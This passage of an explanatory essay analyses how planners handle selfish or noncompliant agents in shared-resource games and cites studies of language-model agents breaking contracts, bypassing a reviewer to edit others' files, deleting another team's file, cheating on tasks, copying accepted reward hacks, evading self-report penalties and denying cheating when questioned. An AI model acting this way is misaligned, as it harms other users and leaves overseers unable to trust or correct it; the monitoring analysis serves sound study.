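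With room for only one agent, level 5 overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet the agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2 per cent of the time. The win rate is high because an agent also "wins" by holding back in an overloaded round. At most 8.5 per cent of rounds had no overload, so at least nine in ten of those wins went to agents that scored a point for staying away and didn't use the resource.

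The comparison with level 1 has a similar weakness. Its agents request access at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, instead of using language models. Agents at the other levels don't have either number. When the capacity is one, the level 1 agents overload the resource in only 26 per cent of rounds. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two chargers should run identical, cheap software in the cars. The result supports this only if the software randomizes at the right rate, since identical agents that learn did worst.

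The crossover near 0.5 may also come partly from the design. At levels 4 and 5, the dispositions start evenly spaced between 0 and 1, so the formula makes the agents request access about half the time on average, whatever the models predict. The resulting three or four requests will usually overload a resource with room for two, but rarely one with room for six. When there is room for six, two or three places stay empty, and the overload rate does not count that waste.

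Johnson defends the small models as typical of what phones and cars can run offline, and cites the tests with Mori as evidence that larger models fail too. But these models only continue a string of digits, and Johnson's software supplies the learning rule and the groups, so the experiment is better evidence about how correlated choices add up than about how current AI agents would behave.

### One operator with many vehicles

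A fleet whose owner minimizes its combined travel time does less harm than the same number of independent selfish drivers, at least on parallel roads. Wan (2012) proves in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* that if travel times on these roads rise with traffic at a steady or increasing rate, everyone is better off when selfish drivers form fleets, and drivers outside the fleets gain most.

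Without a plan, a fleet on the two roads has no effect until it controls 60 of the 100 vehicles. A smaller fleet splits evenly between the roads, and the other drivers adjust until traffic returns to 70/30.

| Vehicles in the fleet | Total cost | Fleet's average trip | Other drivers' average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | 2,750 | 27.5 minutes | 27.5 minutes |
| 80 | 2,712.5 | 27.3 minutes | 26.3 minutes |
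| 100 | 2,700 | 27 minutes | |

*On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* (Toso, Parise and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a threshold can exist on any network with one origin and one destination. On parallel roads, under further conditions, a larger fleet then never makes traffic worse. The paper also cites earlier work in which fleets reduced efficiency on networks with several origins and destinations.

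The same logic applies when a fleet leaves an optimal plan that everyone else follows. Suppose the fleet has 40 vehicles, 24 on the short road and 16 on the long one. If those 16 were independent selfish drivers, they would keep switching to the short road until both roads took equally long. This would happen after ten switches, and the total would be 2,750 minutes. A fleet owner would move only three vehicles, because each further switch would delay the 24 it already has on the short road, and the total would be 2,704.5 minutes.

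A planner that gives the fleet only slow routes loses this protection. With all 40 vehicles on the long road, the owner would move 15 of them to the short one. The total would rise to 2,812.5, above the user equilibrium. This happens because the owner counts the relief to its own vehicles on the long road but not the delay to the 60 others on the short one.

All this assumes that the owner wants short trips for its own vehicles. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) also considers owners that want to help human drivers or slow them down, goals like those in the Csömör simulations.

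### Agents that use more capacity each

An AI agent with many jobs resembles a fleet if it can divide them between servers. If it has to send them all to one place, it has less to gain from leaving a good plan than a small agent does, but it does more harm when it leaves. Suppose an agent on the long road takes up as much room as ten vehicles. Switching to the short road cuts its trip from 30 minutes to 27.5, while a single vehicle that switched would cut its trip to 25.25. The agent's switch adds 50 minutes to the total travel time if each unit of load counts as one vehicle, a hundred times as much as a single vehicle's switch adds. An agent as large as 20 vehicles would gain nothing by switching, because its own load would slow the short road enough to cancel the time saved.

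In Courcoubetis and Dimakis (2025), *Selfish Behavior and Resource Competition in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents queue for resources such as charging stations, and an action that needs twice as many units means twice the wait. The paper proves that selfish agents end up choosing as if a central coordinator directed them, provided their payoffs are proportionally fair, a standard compromise between a high total and an even distribution. Each agent is a tiny part of the whole in this model, so the result does not cover an agent that fills a server by itself.

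### Urgency and bias

A selfish minority can improve on even an optimal plan if the plan leaves out how much people's time is worth to them. Suppose that ten of the 100 drivers are in a hurry and value each minute three times as highly as the others do. The planner does not know this and puts six of them on the short road and four on the long one. If those four switch to the short road, total travel time rises by eight minutes. But the ten hurried drivers save ten minutes in total, which matter as much to them as 30 minutes would to the other drivers, who lose only 18. Giving all ten the short road from the start would be better still. The gain also depends on the hurried drivers being the ones who leave the plan, and drivers who are not in a hurry have a reason to leave it too.

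Agents can also misjudge their costs or pursue goals that a planner cannot guess. *Playing the Wrong Game* (Meir and Parkes, 2018) gives an upper bound on how much such agents can hurt an agent that always takes the best route by its own standards. On series-parallel networks, that agent's cost is never higher than it would be if all the others were like it.

The proof is short for parallel roads. Suppose the agent did worse than it would among its own kind. Then every road its own kind would use must carry more traffic than it would if all the agents were of that kind. This is impossible, because the number of vehicles is the same. So on the two roads, a driver who takes the faster one never needs more than 27.5 minutes, whatever the other 99 do. Compliant agents have no such protection, because they stay on their assigned routes.

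The guarantee is weaker on other networks. Meir and Parkes define a network's width, which is 1 for series-parallel networks and 2 for the Braess network. An agent's cost is at most what it would be if every agent were of its own type and the traffic were multiplied by the width. In the Braess example with 150 vehicles, selfish drivers need two hours each. If 149 drivers take the shortcut whatever the delay, the one remaining selfish driver needs two and a half hours, the same as if there were 300 selfish drivers.

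Some biases help. If drivers on the two roads plan for twice the actual traffic, they judge the short road by 10 + n/2 and the long one by 20 + n/2. These are the marginal costs, so pessimistic drivers reach the system optimum without meaning to. Meir and Parkes show that this kind of pessimism removes all the loss from selfish routing whenever costs are linear. Pessimism beyond that point makes traffic worse again.

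### Agents that follow the crowd

Some agents copy the majority instead of following a plan or looking for the best option. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies mixtures of these herders and selfish agents. On two identical roads, herders do no harm while they make up less than half of the traffic, because selfish drivers balance the roads around them. Above half, the roads stay unbalanced even though all the selfish drivers take the other road.

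In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, 15 AI agents shared two roads with five people and had much the same effect as such a herd. The more options there are, the smaller the share of herders that can affect the equilibrium. With n options, that share is 1/n, so a third is enough with three routes.

A herd of agents that copy one another can also protect a shared resource from selfish agents. In another example, senders on a shared channel choose a power level of up to 1, and each gets its own level multiplied by one minus the average level. If all the senders are selfish, they all choose 1 and get nothing. If 80 per cent of them instead copy one another at a level of one half, the average level is 0.6. The selfish senders then get 0.4 each and the herders 0.2, and the group's average of 0.24 is close to the best possible, 0.25. The herd acts like a group of compliant agents, but its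 plan depends on where it started. It could just as well settle on full power, and then everyone would get nothing.

### Agents that learn at different speeds

Faster learners can gain at the expense of slower ones while the total hardly changes. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulated 200 commuters who learned their routes by trial and error, half from each of two starting points. The average learning rate stayed the same, but one group learned up to five times as fast as the other.

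On a version of the Braess network, the group that learned faster settled into shorter trips, and total travel time was about the same as with equal learning rates. The self-driving cars in Ingolstadt likewise saved time, while the human drivers lost some.

The other test used a simplified Amsterdam metro, in which selfish choices are optimal once everybody has learned them. Travel eventually became efficient on both the pre-2018 network and today's, but this took thousands of rounds when learning rates were very unequal. On today's network, if passengers from the east learned faster than those from the west, the western passengers' trips were still longer at the end than they would be at equilibrium. With a hypothetical line added between the west and Amstel station, some combinations of learning rates kept total travel time above the optimum even after 10,000 rounds.

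## What if nobody can tell who is following the plan?

A planner that can only count vehicles learns the net number of drivers who left their assigned roads. The counts are usually enough to work out the total cost, but not to tell which drivers left or why.

### What the counts show

Suppose the plan for the two roads is the system optimum, with 60 vehicles on the short road and 40 on the long one. The planner counts 70 and 30. Ten drivers assigned to the long road may have taken the short one, or 15 may have done so while five switched the other way, perhaps because they misread their instructions. If ten drivers switch in each direction, the counts match the plan even though 20 drivers ignored it.

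When drivers swap roads this way, total travel time doesn't change, because it depends only on how many vehicles use each road. On longer trips, every driver can disobey the plan without changing those counts. Suppose a trip has two stages, first road A or B and then road C or D. The plan sends 50 vehicles along A and C and 50 along B and D. If every driver takes the wrong road in the second stage, all four roads still carry 50 vehicles.

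The selfish share is harder to estimate than the number of departures, because selfish drivers assigned to the short road stay there and look compliant. Suppose ten of the 100 drivers are selfish, the planner assigns roads at random each day, and every selfish driver assigned to the long road leaves it at once. On about nine days in ten, between two and six drivers would leave. Dividing by the 40 drivers assigned to the long road, the planner would estimate the selfish share at between 5 and 15 per cent. Averaging over many days would narrow that range.

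Averaging doesn't help if selfish drivers watch the traffic and switch one at a time. They stop switching at the user equilibrium, so a count of 70 and 30 is consistent with any share of selfish drivers from about a quarter to 100%.

### The cost of guessing wrong

A planner who expects some drivers to leave the long road can send extra vehicles there to replace them. If d drivers leave and the planner sends e extra vehicles that all comply, the total is 2,700 + (d − e)²/2 minutes.

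| Drivers who leave the long road | Extra vehicles sent there | Short / long road | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 70 / 30 | 2,750 |
| 0 | 10 | 50 / 50 | 2,750 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 / 40 | 2,700 |
| 10 | 5 | 65 / 35 | 2,712.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 55 / 45 | 2,712.5 |

A planner loses 50 minutes by failing to offset ten defectors, or by offsetting ten that don't exist. A planner who considers ten defectors and none equally likely should send five extra vehicles, which limits the loss to 12.5 minutes in either case.

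A planner who prepares for defectors when there are none also gives compliant drivers a stronger reason to defect. With 50 vehicles on each road, a driver who leaves the long road saves 9.75 minutes, about twice as much as under the optimal plan.

In the earlier fishing example, overlooking cheating does much more harm than allowing for cheating that doesn't happen. The year's total falls by more than half if the planner misses one fish a month taken above the sustainable catch, but by only 12 fish if the planner allows for an extra fish a month that nobody takes. A planner in doubt should therefore assume some cheating at the lake, whereas on the roads the best guess is the average.

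### False information before the plan

Agents can also misreport their needs before the plan is made and then follow every instruction. In the earlier example, ten hurried drivers value each minute three times as highly as the other 90 do. If the planner asks who is in a hurry and gives those drivers the short road, which has 60 places, up to 50 other drivers can falsely claim to be in a hurry without displacing anyone who really is.

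If all 100 drivers claim to be in a hurry, the planner can't tell who really is and has to assign roads at random, so about four of the hurried drivers end up on the long road. Swapping them with four ordinary drivers would save the hurried drivers 20 minutes in total, worth 60 to an ordinary driver, and add 20 minutes to the ordinary drivers' trips. The false claims therefore make the group worse off by the equivalent of 40 minutes, nearly as much as ten defectors do. Yet every driver is on the assigned road, and the total travel time is exactly 2,700 minutes.

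### How often do AI agents break an agreement?

Language-model agents often break agreements when told only to do well for themselves. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had agents carry out catering contracts over 11 weeks, alternating between weeks when the customer paid and weeks when the supplier delivered. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main comparison, each agent dealt with a program that kept the contract until the agent broke it.

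Depending on the model and its role, agents broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the final payment once it had received all the goods. In that role, it still complied in 83 per cent of its turns before any breach by the other side. An observer who checked payments one at a time would have thought it fairly reliable, even though it broke nearly all its contracts.

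A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classed 93.6 per cent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6 per cent of the suppliers'. A customer only has to pay, whereas a supplier has to order ingredients that may spoil or fail to arrive. Many of the suppliers' other breaches were probably planning mistakes, since a program designed to comply broke only 2.8 per cent of the same contracts.

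Easier terms did not raise compliance. Agents broke contracts about as often when they had a 95 per cent chance of being able to fulfil them as when they had a 55 per cent chance. Clauses that allowed substitute dishes or late delivery made no clear difference either. A planner therefore can't assume that agents will follow a plan just because doing so is easy.

The customer in these games sees how much food arrives but not the supplier's stock, prices or spoilage, so it can't tell whether the supplier chose to deliver less or had bad luck. If it mistakes bad luck for a choice, it could stop complying too, since the language-model agents nearly always stopped complying once their partner had.

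These rates partly reflect the instructions, which told the agents to maximize their own gain. When Sajja and Zimmermann prohibited breaches or told the agents they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. The agents also earned less, especially as suppliers. An owner who wants higher profits has a reason to leave out the prohibition, and a planner usually can't see what an owner has told an agent.

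### Breaking the rules to help

An agent that departs from a plan may be trying to help another agent. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, gave two agents separate programming tasks in a shared codebase. One agent needed changes to files the other owned, and the rules required it to request them from a reviewer. When the reviewer became unavailable, the owner often made the changes itself, although it gained nothing from them.

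Such favors occurred in 58.8 per cent of runs in FavorBench, a set of small artificial projects, and in 95 per cent of runs in CooperBench, which uses real projects. Each run contained at least ten tasks. The rates by task were 47 and 70 per cent, respectively.

In some FavorBench tasks, the most obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent team. A safe alternative always existed, but 43.7 per cent of the favors on these tasks harmed that team. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always avoided the harm, while the three other models caused it in 25 to 75 per cent of cases.

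With the reviewer unavailable, following the rules usually meant leaving the first agent's task undone. So the agents were departing from a plan that had stopped working, as drivers do when they leave an overcrowded road. But a planner who expected selfish behavior would have expected the owner to do nothing. Owners did stop helping when they had too little time. With GPT-6 Luna, cutting the owner's turns per task from 15 to eight halved the rate of favors from 86 to 43 per cent, and with four turns there were none.

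Access checks could not catch these departures, because the owners had permission to edit their own files. To spot them, an observer would have to know which edits each agent's own task required. The most effective instruction, which told GPT-6 Luna agents to edit only what their own tasks needed, ended the favors. Telling them to send requests only to the reviewer left the rate of favors at 61 per cent, because owners read the requests in the shared channel and volunteered.

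### When agents stop reporting

Some schemes rely on agents to report on themselves, which makes them easy to evade for agents that ignore the plan. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scheme, DRIVE, a method for teaching agents to cooperate. In the paper's example, two agents each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0.

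Under DRIVE, an agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its payoff to its neighbors. Each neighbor replies with its own average payoff minus the reported payoff. If a defector reports 5 to a cooperator averaging 0, the cooperator replies with −5. The defector adds −5 to its own payoff, and the cooperator subtracts −5 from its own. The defector then learns from a payoff of 0 and the cooperator from a payoff of 5, so defecting no longer gives the defector an advantage.

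| What the agents do when one defects | Defector's payoff | Cooperator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both take part in the exchange | 0 | 5 |
| The defector sends no report | 5 | 0 |
| The cooperator sends no reply | 5 | 0 |

Altmann and colleagues argue that withholding reports brings no stable advantage, since a silent agent also gives up possible benefits from the exchange. Their example doesn't support this, because the silent defector keeps 5, more than the 3 it would earn by cooperating.

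False replies can also cancel a defector's penalty or punish a cooperator. Silent neighbors do less damage in larger groups, because a reporting agent takes the lowest reply it receives and one honest neighbor is enough to penalize it. But as Altmann and colleagues acknowledge, no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never reports. These results concern a mathematical game and agents trained in simple simulations, but the rules of the exchange are what let a silent defector escape punishment, so language-model agents could do the same.

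Questioning the agents is also unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

### Cheating rates by model

How often AI agents break rules varies widely between models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

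The table combines rates from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
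| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A planner can't use these figures as estimates of the selfish share. They measure how often one model cheats in scenarios that Gray Swan chose, not what fraction of a mixed population ignores a particular plan. The agent that deleted the file, for example, was doing its assigned task badly, not acting selfishly. The selfish share also depends on how many agents run on each model and how much they gain by leaving the plan.

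Rates of cheating can also change when agents observe one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Part of this gap could reflect other differences between the two groups, but in controlled experiments, agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Publishing the names and methods of defectors might therefore lead more agents to defect.

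### What each remedy must observe

The remedies differ in how much a planner has to know about each agent.

| Remedy | What the planner must observe | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logged actions | What each agent did and what the plan assigned to it | Agents misreport their needs |
| Enforced quotas | Every request as it arrives, and the true capacity | Places go to agents that need them less |
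| Agent identities | Which owner is behind each agent | A known agent still ignores the plan |
| Payments tied to outcomes | A result that the agent controls | Bad luck looks like defection |
| Plans that need no trust | The cost of each option and how agents choose | The group gives up the gain from a better plan |

Logs are useful only if somebody reads them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, includes 25 cases in which agents both overstepped their authority and deceived people. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because an agent that successfully erased its traces would be less likely to appear in the collection.

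Reading logs also produces errors. UK AISI, which tested the five models, used a language model to search full records of their reasoning and actions for cheating. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the language model may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on such judgments by planting opportunities to cheat and using software to detect when a model takes one. A planner could similarly leave a tempting place on a server unassigned and record which agents take it.

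On the two roads, the planner has to check only the 40 drivers assigned to the long road, because the others have no selfish reason to leave. Random checks are enough if there is a penalty. Leaving the long road saves 4.75 minutes, so if the planner checks one trip in 20, a fine worth slightly more than 95 minutes makes leaving worse than staying on average. This works only if the planner can identify the driver and collect the fine.

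An enforced quota can keep total travel time down without identifying anyone. A gate that closes after 60 vehicles have entered the short road keeps the total at 2,700 minutes, no matter which vehicles they are. But if ten defectors arrive early, ten drivers assigned to the short road have to take the long one. The gate also gives agents a reason to arrive first, and software agents can flood it with requests. The planner still has to know the right limit, since closing the gate after 50 vehicles adds 50 minutes to the total.

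Quotas per agent also require reliable identities. Suppose five owners each run one agent on a server, and the agents split its 20 units of computing power equally, so each gets four. If one owner registers a second agent, each agent's share falls to 3.3 units. That owner now gets 6.7 units and the other four each lose a sixth of their computing power, although all six agents stay within their quotas.

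The tolls described earlier can work without a record of who was assigned which road, because the planner only has to see which road each vehicle takes. Payments based on the group's total travel time would be much weaker, because the first defector adds only half a minute to a total of 2,700 minutes, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation in traffic.

For the catering contracts, a third party could hold the customer's money and release it on delivery. This would prevent the customer from withholding the last payment, and the third party would only have to see the deliveries. Paying suppliers by delivery would still penalize those whose ingredients spoiled.

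### How much is checking worth?

A planner doesn't need to know who complies if its plan recommends only what selfish agents would choose anyway, which on the two roads is the 70/30 split. But it still needs to know that the agents will recognize the faster road and take it, which some of the language-model agents in the road experiments failed to do.

Perfect checking can save at most 50 minutes on the two roads compared with this plan, or just under 2 per cent. If checking adds more time than that, the planner should accept the 70/30 split. It should also accept the split if its estimate of the number of defectors is usually wrong by more than ten in either direction, because the errors add more time than the better plan saves.

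Checking who follows the plan can help much more on other networks. On the Braess network with 150 vehicles, making sure that everyone follows the best plan would save 15 minutes per trip, or 12.5 per cent of the total travel time.
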